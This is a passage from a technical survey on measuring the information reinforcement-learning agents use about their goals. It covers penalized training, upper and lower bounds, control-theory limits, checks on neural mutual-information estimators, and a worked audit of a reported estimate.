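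The order was different on handwritten digits, where the task was to keep as little information as possible about an image while still predicting the digit. A dual method came closest to the theoretical curve, followed by a critic-based method and then the variational one. If an agent's averaged policy has several separate peaks, it probably resembles the digit data more than the normal data.

Variational methods require the least computation, since they need one pass per state in each training step. Dual methods compare every state in the batch with every sampled action. The survey also describes a variational method in which a second network supplies the weights for any β, so one training run traces the whole curve.

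### The limit on sampled actions

Lei and colleagues' estimator, NERD, is a dual method. When its generator was allowed only 0.28 bits on their handwritten digits, it learned to produce the average of all the digits, which was not in the list of recorded images that Blahut–Arimoto used.

To compute F, NERD draws M samples from the generator. Choosing one item from a list of M takes at most log₂ M bits, so the estimate works only up to about log₂ M bits, and raising that limit by one bit requires twice as many samples. For small colour photographs, Lei and colleagues used M = 40,000, which sets the limit at 15.3 bits. Problems can begin below the limit. On normally distributed data with 20 dimensions, NERD was accurate below 10 bits and numerically unstable above.

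A finite sampled list can still give a valid upper bound, because the list is also a distribution and F is valid for any distribution. The investigator only has to compute F on states that were not used in training the generator. An agent with 18 joystick actions doesn't need a sampled list.

*Estimating Rate-Distortion Functions Using the Energy-Based Model* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dual method that also yields the policy. A network assigns an energy E(a) to each action, and q is proportional to e^(−E(a)). The policy is proportional to e^(−E(a) + βU), so the same network represents both. Each training step compares the average gradient of E over actions drawn from the policy with the average over actions drawn from q. These averages are equal when q matches the averaged policy, which is also where Blahut–Arimoto stops.

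The method draws an action by starting at a random point and repeatedly moving towards lower energy, with some noise added to each move. It therefore needs continuous actions and a utility that changes smoothly with the action, such as the distance from a target. It performed about as well as NERD on normally distributed data. Both were accurate in two and five dimensions but made errors in ten dimensions when the information was high. Wu and colleagues attribute these errors to the same exponential growth in the number of samples.

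All of these methods need the utility of each action in advance, which a log of past episodes may not provide.

### Training with an information penalty

Penalized training obtains the missing utilities by letting the agent try other actions. It maximizes

average total reward − λ × (information, summed over steps)

Here λ corresponds to 1/β, so a larger λ makes the policy use fewer bits. Three papers from 2020 used this objective to make agents more robust to changes in their surroundings. They mainly report rewards or costs rather than bits, but their designs show what it would take to measure the required information with such training.

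In *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) pass everything the policy uses through a small set of internal variables. A separate MINE critic for each time step estimates how much information these variables carry about the state. Training penalizes the sum of these estimates, so a fact the agent remembers for 25 steps can be penalized 25 times.

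In one task, a robot on a line had five steps to reach a target 3 metres from a wall, without going beyond 5 metres and falling into lava. An ordinary policy drove straight to the target. The penalized policy moved left until it hit the wall, then went right, wherever it started. During training the ordinary policy had the lower average cost, 31.0 against 36.2. When the variance of the sensor noise rose from 0.0001 to 1, the ordinary policy's cost rose to 172.4, while the penalized policy's rose only to 37.4.

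The second task was to catch a ball using camera images. In training, the penalized policy missed by an average of 0.18 metres, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary one. With heavy image noise, the penalized policy missed by an average of 0.27 metres and the ordinary one by 1.87. The penalized policy also performed better against six of seven new backgrounds. The exception was reddish, like the brick wall used in training.

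In the third task, a robot arm had to lift a mug. The penalized policy failed in 9.4% of attempts and the ordinary one in 10.7%. When the mug could face any direction, the failure rates rose to 13.2% and 18.2%. When its position varied more, both policies failed in about 36% of attempts. This fits the idea that the penalty removes unnecessary information, because a mug's position matters more for grasping it than its rotation does.

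*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses a variational penalty, with a standard normal distribution as the reference for the code. A heavy penalty at the start can keep a policy from learning anything, so the penalty starts at zero and increases gradually. Each stage gives a different tradeoff between reward and information, so one run could supply many candidate points for the curve.

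Their agents learned to balance a pole on a cart, with pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and pushing forces from 7 to 13. An agent with a well-chosen penalty also scored above 195 out of 200 with lengths up to 6.8 and forces up to 160. The number of unfamiliar settings (out of 20) that an agent could handle rose as the penalty's weight increased from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, then fell sharply at higher weights.

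Malloy and colleagues penalize I(S;A) directly, using their single normal distribution to approximate the averaged policy. They trained simulated four-legged walkers and double pendulums, then changed friction, mass, force and gravity, first by up to 5% and then by 5 to 10%. The penalized agents largely kept their performance, while agents trained with two related methods lost much of theirs.

They also describe a version that adjusts the weight automatically to reach a chosen number of bits. This comes closest to measuring a point on the information–utility curve, because the investigator fixes the information and observes the reward. If its mean and variance are correct, their approximation never underestimates the information, since no distribution with the same variance has more entropy than a normal one. During training, however, the running estimates of both lag behind the changing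 policy.

### What a trained policy proves

If a trained policy achieves utility u, then

information required for u ≤ information the policy uses ≤ any overestimate of that information

A bad penalty or a poor optimizer makes the upper limit on the required information loose but still valid. Underestimating the information the policy uses can make it invalid. If a policy uses 3 bits and a critic estimates 1, the task could require any amount up to 3 bits, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the task requires.

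Training against a critic makes this error more likely, because the policy's objective improves whenever the critic fails to detect information the policy uses. Suppose the agent at the fork encodes its goal in two numbers. It tosses a fair coin to set the first to +1 or −1, then makes the second equal to the first if the goal is on the left and its negative if the goal is on the right. Each number alone is independent of the goal, so a critic that scores the numbers separately and adds the scores can estimate at most 0 bits. The agent's next layer multiplies the two numbers, recovers the goal and always turns correctly, which takes 0.722 bits. A stronger critic would detect this code, but further training could then push the policy towards another code that the stronger critic fails to detect.

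Selecting the best result adds another error. Pacelli and Majumdar choose the training round with the lowest critic estimate among those that meet a limit on cost. For the ball task, they trained with 13 penalty weights for 100 rounds each, giving up to 1,300 candidates. If all the candidates used the same amount of information and the critic's errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 bits, the lowest estimate would be about 1 bit too low.

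Pacelli and Majumdar cite a theorem that limits a policy's cost in changed surroundings using the information the policy uses. They acknowledge in a footnote that the theorem needs an overestimate of this information, while MINE gives an underestimate. They argue that minimizing the MINE estimate still works in practice, and their results support this for robustness, which can improve even if the estimated number of bits is wrong.

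The lava task also shows how loose a trained policy's limit can be. In the paper's equations, each push changes the robot's speed, which then changes its position. The fixed pushes −5, 0, 3, −3 and 0 send the robot into the wall from any starting point and then move it exactly 3 metres to the right. By the paper's cost formula, the average cost of this sequence is about 13.8, less than half that of either trained policy. The pushes never depend on the robot's position, so the task requires 0 bits about the state at the costs the trained policies reached.

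To obtain a valid upper limit from penalized training, the investigator should separate training from measurement:

1. Train policies with several penalty weights, using any convenient estimate of information.
2. Freeze them and choose which to report, using one set of episodes.
3. On a second set, fit a network q(a|s) that predicts the chosen policy's actions without seeing the goal.
4. On a third set, compute the average utility and the mean of KL(π(·|s,g) ‖ q(·|s)).

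Any error in q now raises the result on average. For the fork agent that errs 10% of the time, the correct averaged policy goes left with probability 0.74. If the fitted value is 0.70, the result is 0.363 bits instead of 0.358. For a whole episode, q should also take the earlier states and actions as input, and the investigator should sum the divergences over steps. Both averages still need to be reported with error bars.

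For a single decision, two measured policies also give an upper limit on the information needed for any utility between theirs. An agent can toss a coin to choose which policy to follow, and it then uses at most the average of their bits. At the fork, an even mixture of "always left" and "always correct" succeeds 90% of the time and uses at most 0.361 bits, the average of 0 and 0.722. It actually uses 0.269 bits, because it amounts to turning left when the goal is on the left and tossing a coin when the goal is on the right.

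### Bounding the requirement from below

Training more policies cannot establish a lower limit on the required information, because an undiscovered policy might use less information. Establishing a lower limit requires an argument that covers every policy.

For single decisions with a few actions, the network q used for the upper limit can supply one. For each state and action, compute

c(a|s) = Σ p(g|s) e^(βU(s,g,a)) / Z(s,g), summed over goals

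No policy can bring the objective I(G;A|S) − β × (average utility) below

F(q) − mean over states of ln max c(a|s)

where the maximum is over actions. At the fork, with q going left with probability 0.8, c is 1.050 for left and 0.800 for right. At 91.7% success, the required information must therefore be at least 0.250 bits. The upper limit from the same q was 0.321 and the true value is 0.309. As q approaches its best value, the two limits meet.

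With continuous actions, the sums and maxima become much harder to compute. Lei and colleagues report that an earlier lower bound for image compression was hard to raise above the logarithm of the number of samples, and argue that the number of samples any such bound needs grows exponentially with the information.

For long tasks, the success rate alone can provide a lower limit. Let u₀ be the highest success rate any agent could reach without knowing the goal. An agent with success rate u above u₀ must use at least

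u log₂(u/u₀) + (1 − u) log₂((1 − u)/(1 − u₀)) bits

of information about the goal over the episode. To see why, compare the agent's real episodes with shuffled ones, in which a random goal replaces the agent's own. The KL divergence between the two sets is the information the agent used about the goal, provided the goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. Success is a yes-or-no fact about each episode, so by the data-processing inequality, it cannot distinguish the two sets better than the full episodes do. In the shuffled set, the success rate is at most u₀, because the agent's behaviour has nothing to do with the goal.

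Consider a robot that must deliver a parcel to one of 1,000 equally likely rooms and can try only one. Without the address, its success rate is at most 1 in 1,000. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it uses between 9.79 and H(G) = 9.97 bits of information about the address. This calculation needs no critic and works for any network. The sample-size limit that McAllester and Stratos proved for guaranteed lower bounds does not apply, because the investigator already knows the distribution of goals and the value of u₀.

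The lower limit depends on u₀ being correct. If the robot has time to try ten rooms, u₀ is 0.01 and the lower limit falls to 6.5 bits. The success rate of one agent trained without the address is not enough to establish u₀, because another agent might do better without the address. The limit can also be weak when some goals are much more common than others. At the fork, u₀ is 0.8, so 90% success gives a lower limit of 0.053 bits, while the true requirement is 0.253 bits.

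Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, study the reverse problem of how much reward any policy can earn with a given sensor. They measure the task-relevant information the sensor provides and use a generalized version of Fano's inequality, which links information to the probability of error, to derive an upper limit on the reward for a single decision. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, extends the limit to longer tasks. They test the limit on the lava task, on catching a falling object and on avoiding obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. In each case they compare it with the reward of an actual policy, and the best possible reward lies between the two. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (2026) approaches such limits through the identity that also produces the ln Z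 term in F.

### Control problems with a known minimum

In some control problems, the required information about the state has an exact formula. Suppose a system's error x doubles at every step unless the controller corrects it:

xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ

where u now stands for the control action. Doubling a variable adds 1 bit to its differential entropy, and each action removes as much entropy as it carries information about the error. After T steps, given all the actions,

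entropy of the error = initial entropy + T − total information used

If the mean squared error stays bounded, this entropy cannot keep growing. The controller must therefore use at least 1 bit per step in the long run, regardless of its network or memory. More generally, an error that grows by a factor of k > 1 per step requires at least log₂ k bits per step. Control engineers call this the data-rate theorem.

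A simple controller can reach the limit if the error starts uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. It subtracts 1 when the error is positive and adds 1 when it is negative, which keeps the error in the same range and uses exactly 1 bit per step. Cancelling the error completely at the first step would take infinitely many bits, because the controller would have to transmit a real number.

Keeping the error small costs more than keeping it bounded. Suppose the system also receives normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 at each step. To keep the mean squared error at D, a controller that observes the error directly needs

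½ log₂( 4D / (D − 1) ) bits per step

| Mean squared error D | Required information (bits per step) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.73 |
| 1.5 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| Any finite value | More than 1 |

The new noise arrives after the controller has acted, so D cannot fall below 1, and reaching 1 would take infinitely many bits. Extending the entropy argument to include the noise shows that no controller can do better than this formula. The policy that achieves it is linear, with added normally distributed noise.

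In *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, Fox and Tishby (2016) study systems with many variables, imperfect sensors, and linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise (LQG). Their controllers are memoryless, meaning they respond only to the latest observation. They show that the mutual information between observation and action is a lower limit on the bits that must pass from sensor to motor, though a digital channel may require more.

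Their best controller splits its estimate of the state into independent components and gives each a value λᵢ, which measures how much acting on that component would reduce the cost. It ignores components with λᵢ at or below 1/β and responds to the others with strength 1 − 1/(βλᵢ). Lowering β makes the controller drop components one by one, so it becomes simpler as it uses fewer bits.

Fox and Tishby search only among linear controllers with normally distributed noise. They note that linear controllers with limited memory are not optimal for every control problem, and do not establish when a linear controller is the best memoryless controller. Their minimum is therefore always an upper limit on the information the task requires, but it is a lower limit for a neural network only if a separate proof rules out better nonlinear controllers.

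## Checking an estimate and judging a reported one

The value of an estimate doesn't show whether it is correct. The four checks below, done in order, catch most errors before anyone interprets the result. The first takes the least work, and an estimate that fails it doesn't need the others.

### Shuffled goals

One way to check an estimate is to give each episode the goal of another episode, chosen at random, and repeat the whole estimate. The new goals had no influence on the actions, so the result should be about 0. A clearly positive value is an error, usually because a critic has memorized its data or the sample is too small. Foresti and colleagues ran such a test on short vectors that summarized unrelated photographs. KSG and the three critic-based estimators gave 0.00, but MINDE-J was off by 5.9 bits.

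The investigator has to train a new critic on the shuffled data. Scoring shuffled pairs with the old critic doesn't test the estimate, because the Donsker–Varadhan formula then takes the mean score and subtracts the logarithm of the mean exponentiated score over the same pairs, which can never give a positive result. For the fork agent that errs 10% of the time, the best critic for the original pairs would give −0.454 bits on shuffled ones.

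Shuffling goals between whole episodes can also expose data wrongly split by step instead of by episode. With that split, a critic that recognizes each episode from some quirk of the steering can learn its shuffled goal, and the estimate can reach the full 0.722 bits. Shuffling goals step by step would hide the mistake, because no episode would have a single goal to memorize.

Repeating the shuffle 99 times shows how far chance alone can raise the estimate. The estimate from the unshuffled data should exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. Subtracting the shuffled average does not reliably correct the estimate, because the error can grow with the true value. MINDE-J's error rose from 5.9 bits for unrelated photographs to 9.4 bits for pairs that shared 3.3 bits.

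Estimates of I(G;A|S) need a further control. Shuffling goals separates them from the states as well as from the actions, so it cannot detect whether the critic responds only to which goals go with which states. A control that keeps each goal with its state and replaces the actions with random ones can detect this, because the true I(G;A|S) is then 0, even if the states reveal a lot about the goals.

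### A planted truth

An estimator that always gave 0 would pass every test so far. WKL seems to have given 0 throughout on the photograph vectors, where its error again equalled the true value at every level. The next check is therefore to build data with a known answer and see whether the estimator returns it.

1. Draw the fork's goal as usual, left with probability 0.8. Show it as an image, for example a random handwritten 0 for left and a random handwritten 1 for right.
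2. Let a perfect policy turn towards the goal, and estimate the information between image and turn. The answer should be 0.722 bits.
3. Flip the goal in 10% of episodes before the policy sees it, but leave the image as it was. The answer should fall to 0.358 bits.
4. Raise the flip rate to 25% and then 50%. The answers should be 0.123 bits and 0.

The random images of a class and the random flips both come from Lee and Rhee (2024), *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*. They require images whose class a simple classifier can identify without error, since unreadable images would lower the true value. Their formula for the flips multiplies the entropy of the class by 1 − H(flip rate). This is correct for equally likely classes, but at the fork it would give 0.383 bits, so a perfect estimator would appear 0.025 bits too low. The safe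 formula is the entropy of the turn minus H(flip rate), which gives 0.827 − 0.469 = 0.358 bits.

An estimator that confuses these levels would mislead an investigator about the agent. Foresti and colleagues tested one level that happens to be 0.72 bits. From raw images of digits, MINE was off by 0.35 bits at this level and NWJ by 0.59. Underestimating by 0.35 bits would make the perfect policy look like the one that errs 10% of the time.

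The planted image should resemble the agent's real input in size, clutter and number of records. When Lee and Rhee laid digits over random photographs, all their estimators became much less accurate at 2 bits once the background passed 40% of its full strength. The ranking of the estimators also depended on the type of data. At 10 bits, SMILE with its tightest clipping had a typical error of 0.6 bits on text and 2.0 on images, while NWJ had 1.6 on text and 1.3 on images. A larger critic is unlikely to fix a failed check. In the same benchmark, critics with one to five layers all had a bias of about 0.3 bits when images shared 2 bits.

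Failing this check is more informative than passing it, because a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1 are easy to tell apart, and a real agent may respond to something much subtler. For continuous actions, the check can use a linear control problem with a known answer.

### Self-consistency

On the agent's own data nobody knows the true value, but estimates still have to agree with one another. Song and Ermon proposed three tests based on properties that mutual information always has:

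- *Independence.* If X and Y are independent, the estimate is 0.
- *Data processing.* Processing X or Y doesn't raise the estimate, and adding a processed copy next to the original doesn't change it.
- *Additivity.* Two independent copies of the data, joined side by side, give twice the estimate.

They tried the tests on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, with a whole image as X and its top few rows as Y. To test data processing, they used two joined copies of the image as X, and its top rows joined with a version that had three fewer rows as Y, which should leave the estimate unchanged. To test additivity, they used two unrelated images joined together as X and the top rows of each as Y.

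| Estimator | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| MINE | Passed | Failed on digits | Failed |
| SMILE | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Generative model of the images | Failed | Failed on photographs | Passed |

None of the four passed everything. With many rows visible, the critic-based estimates hardly rose at all when the information doubled.

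Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern for critics. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (2025) found that most of the methods it compared correctly gave 0 for independent images. In *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025), almost all the estimators passed the first two tests, but none passed the additivity test. Diffusion-based methods have done better. *MINDE* (2023) reports excellent results in all three tests for every variant of its estimator, and *MMG* (2025) reports that its estimator also passes them. In both papers, the developers tested their own method on handwritten digits, which *MINDE* first compressed. A method that passes on digits may not pass on other data, since MINDE-J gave 5.9 bits for unrelated photographs. The tests are still used, for example in *MIST* (2025), but an investigator has to repeat them on the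 agent's own records.

Lee and Rhee consider the tests potentially very misleading because they don't compare the estimate with a true value. An estimator that always gave half the true information would pass all three. The tests can therefore rule out an estimator but can't show that its values are accurate, which is why the check against a planted true value comes first.

Additivity can be tested for an agent by joining pairs of unrelated episodes, so that the critic receives two goals and two turns. The estimate for the fork agent that errs 10% of the time should then double from 0.358 to 0.716 bits. If an estimate doesn't double, the reason may only be that the doubled value is out of the estimator's range. For instance, an InfoNCE estimate of 6 bits from batches of 1,024 cannot double to 12, because the batch size limits it to 10, but the original estimate may still be sound.

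A data-processing failure can even improve the estimate. If shrinking the camera image raises a lower bound from 0.4 to 0.6 bits, the critic was missing information in the full image, and 0.6 is the better figure. Lee and Rhee saw the same failure in an image-recognition network, where estimates were lower for early layers than for later ones.

### Sample size, batch size and seed

The fourth check is to change settings that have nothing to do with the agent. If the estimate changes with the number of episodes, it still contains sampling error. Two sample sizes are not enough to see this, because the error can grow for a while as data is added. In tests by Foresti and colleagues, one MINE network's average error rose from 1.8 bits with 1,000 pairs to 2.1 bits with 5,000.

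When the error is proportional to 1/N, *Estimating mutual information and multi-information in large networks* recommends subsample sizes evenly spaced in 1/N, with the number of random subsamples of each size proportional to 1/N². With 1,000 episodes, good sizes are 250, 400 and 1,000, with about 16 subsamples of 250 and six of 400. *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024), a study of brain recordings, combines this kind of extrapolation with the shuffling check. It uses unbroken stretches of the recording as subsamples, so that small samples keep the correlations between successive moments. It found no significant mutual information between any two neurons after shuffling each neuron's activity in time.

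Doubling the batch size shows whether an InfoNCE estimate is limited by its ceiling, which is the log of the batch size. If the estimate rises by almost exactly one bit with each doubling, it reflects the batch size rather than the information the agent uses.

Two kinds of random seed can change the result. Changing the critic's seed shows how stable the estimator is, though different seeds can all give the same wrong value. Changing the agent's training seed produces a different policy, which may actually use a different amount of information. Combining both sources of variation in one error bar would hide whether the spread came from the estimator or the agent.

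### Whether the information matters for success

An estimate can pass all these checks and still describe information that doesn't help the agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, separate the correlations between a system and its surroundings into those that affect its survival and those that don't. They scramble the correlations, let the system continue under the same dynamics, and compare its viability after a chosen time with what it would have been without the scrambling. The difference is the viability value of the information. For example, swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many survive the year, but moving birds to random forests separates them from the food they have hidden, so more of them die.

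Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by how low the system's entropy stays. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) describes another natural choice, the probability that the system ends up in a chosen set of states. At the fork, that set can be the outcomes in which the agent reaches its goal, so viability is the success rate. This uses Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method but gives up one of their aims, a measure that doesn't depend on a goal assigned from outside.

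Scrambling the goal at the fork means drawing a second goal independently, also left with probability 0.8, and giving it to the policy in place of the real one. A policy that always turns towards the goal it receives will then succeed only when the two goals agree, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

| Policy at the fork | Success | Success with an independent goal | Viability value |
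|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Always turns towards the goal | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Errs 10% of the time whatever the goal | 0.90 | 0.644 | 0.256 |
| Correct when the goal is left, tosses a coin when it is right | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Always turns away from the goal | 0.00 | 0.32 | −0.32 |

The last row shows information that harms the agent, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. Mutual information is 0.722 bits for both the perfect policy and its opposite, but scrambling distinguishes them.

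Scrambling the goal measures how much a particular policy relies on it, which can differ from how much the goal information could improve success. The perfect policy's success rate falls by 0.32 under scrambling, but the information is worth only 0.2 to the best policy, because an agent without a reliable goal could always turn left and succeed 80% of the time. The perfect policy loses a further 0.12 because it keeps acting on the scrambled goal. An agent that always turns left doesn't rely on the goal at all, although it could gain 0.2 by learning to use it. To measure what the information is worth, one must compare the best policy that has the goal with the best policy that doesn't.

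#### Scrambling part of the information

Full scrambling shows that some of the information matters, but not which information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also use partial scrambling, which merges some situations so that the system can no longer distinguish them. They look for the merger that preserves the fewest bits while leaving viability unchanged, and call those bits the semantic information.

In the worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which one, so it has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat food from one place away, so it doesn't need to know which of the three middle places holds the food. Merging those three places leaves 1.37 bits, about 60% of what the agent had.

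Scrambling part of a trained policy's goal can show whether that part matters for success. Suppose the goal at the fork also specifies cheddar or brie with equal probability, and the agent turns correctly and also sounds a horn when the goal is cheddar. The agent uses 1.722 bits of information about its goal. Scrambling the type of cheese leaves the success rate at 100%, so only 0.722 bits matter for success.

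The result is an upper limit, possibly a loose one, on the required information, because the policy with merged goals succeeds equally often. At the original fork there are only two goals, so an investigator can merge both or neither. Merging both lowers the success of the agent that errs 10% of the time, so all of its 0.358 bits count as semantic, although 90% success requires only 0.253.

Noise can replace mergers when the information is continuous. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, simulated a forager that moves in straight lines and turns towards food when its sensor detects it. They added a random error to the direction, up to a fraction η of a half-turn either way, so that each detection carried log₂(1/η) bits. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. The forager's average lifetime hardly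 changed until the noise passed a threshold, then fell steeply. The number of bits at that threshold is a finite measure of how precisely the forager needs to know the direction, whereas plain mutual information is infinite.

### Inputs the network never saw

A drop in success after scrambling may mean that the policy relied on the information, or that the scrambled input was so strange that the network broke down. Suppose the camera shows a flag marking the goal at the fork. In training, the flag and the goal input always agreed, but after scrambling they disagree in 32% of episodes. A network that follows the goal input would succeed 68% of the time, and so would one that steers by the flag but freezes whenever the two disagree.

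The agents' actions can distinguish these two cases, because one agent drives to the wrong side and the other stops. In general, the remedy is to draw only substitutes that could really have occurred. Kolchinsky and Wolpert do this in a thought experiment in which they move hurricanes only to other places with a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere, where the hurricanes do about as well for the next hour. A hurricane moved over a desert would soon collapse, but that would only show that it needs warm water, not that it uses information about its surroundings.

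The investigator can draw a plausible substitute goal from p(g|s), the distribution of goals that occur in the current state. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's partial scrambling does the same if it merges the situations that share a state and differ only in their goal. The investigator should draw one substitute per episode, because the network was also never trained on goals that change at every step. In a long episode, the substitute must remain possible in later states too.

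When substitute goals must be plausible given the image, a visible flag leaves only the real goal, so the substitution changes nothing and success stays at 100%. That is the correct result for measuring what the goal input adds to the image, but it doesn't show whether the network steers by the flag or by the goal input. Because the two always occur together, separating them requires an unnatural combination of flag and goal.

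An investigator who needs such a combination can add a control by exchanging something equally conspicuous that shouldn't matter, such as the wallpaper, between episodes with the same goal. If success falls by 0.3 after this exchange too, the network is reacting to strangeness, and the drop after scrambling the goal is weak evidence of how much the network relies on the goal. Training with mismatched goals would make them familiar, but it would also produce a different policy from the one under study.

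### An audit

In an invented example, someone claims that an agent with four discrete actions uses 9.8 bits of goal information per step. The estimate comes from an InfoNCE critic with batches of 1,024.

A choice among four actions can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the claim is false. A reader can tell this without knowing anything about the agent, the critic or the goals, and an error bar on the estimate would not change the conclusion.

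The estimate is just below log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, the ceiling set by the batch size. It can't be in nats, because the ceiling would then be 6.93. The critic has therefore identified almost every matched record in its batches. It could not do this from goals and actions alone, even by memorizing the training data. With only four actions, hundreds of records in each batch have the same action and so receive the same score. These ties keep InfoNCE at or below the entropy of the actions.

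A likely explanation is that the critic also received the state, and that the investigator drew the wrong goals for comparison from all episodes instead of from p(g|s). If the camera shows where the goal is, the critic can match goals to images and ignore the actions. It then estimates

I(G;S,A) = I(G;S) + I(G;A|S)

The first term does not depend on the agent's behaviour, and it can exceed 10 bits if goals rarely repeat. Shuffling the goals would not have revealed the mistake, because the estimate would have been 0, the expected result. Replacing the actions with random ones would have revealed it, because the estimate would have stayed near 9.8.

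Lowering the figure to 2 bits would not fix the claim either, because an agent that ignored its goal entirely could have produced the same 9.8. The figure would be possible if "per step" were a mistake for "per episode", because five choices among four actions can carry 10 bits. Otherwise the investigator has to start again, and with only four actions and access to the policy, they can query it under many goals without using a critic.

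A claim of 1.8 bits would have been harder to refute, but counting the logged actions might be enough. If the agent takes one action 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three, the entropy of its actions is 0.63 bits, so it cannot use more than that per step.

### What a report should state

Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that their measures depend on the division between system and environment, the timescale and the initial distribution. Any figure for used information depends on the same three things, so a reader needs to know them, along with enough detail to repeat the audit above.

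- The quantity: whether it is used or required information, the formula with its conditioning variables, and whether the bits are per step or per episode.
- The agent boundary, including memory and sources of randomness, with the result at a second boundary.
- How the investigator recorded states, goals and actions, and the resolution of any continuous action.
- How often each goal and state occurred, whether comparison goals came from p(g|s) or p(g), and the number of independent episodes.
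- Whether the policy's randomness was on, its success rate, and the best known success rate without the goal.
- The estimator, its batch size and stopping rule, and whether the figure comes from training or test data.
- The ceilings set by the number of actions, the entropy of the actions, the entropy of the goal and the batch.
- The results with shuffled goals and with random actions, and the planted values next to the estimates of them. At least one planted value should be close to the reported figure.
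- Estimates at several sample and batch sizes, with separate spreads for critic seeds and agent seeds.
- For any claim that the information matters: what the investigator scrambled, where the substitutes came from, and the success rate before and after.
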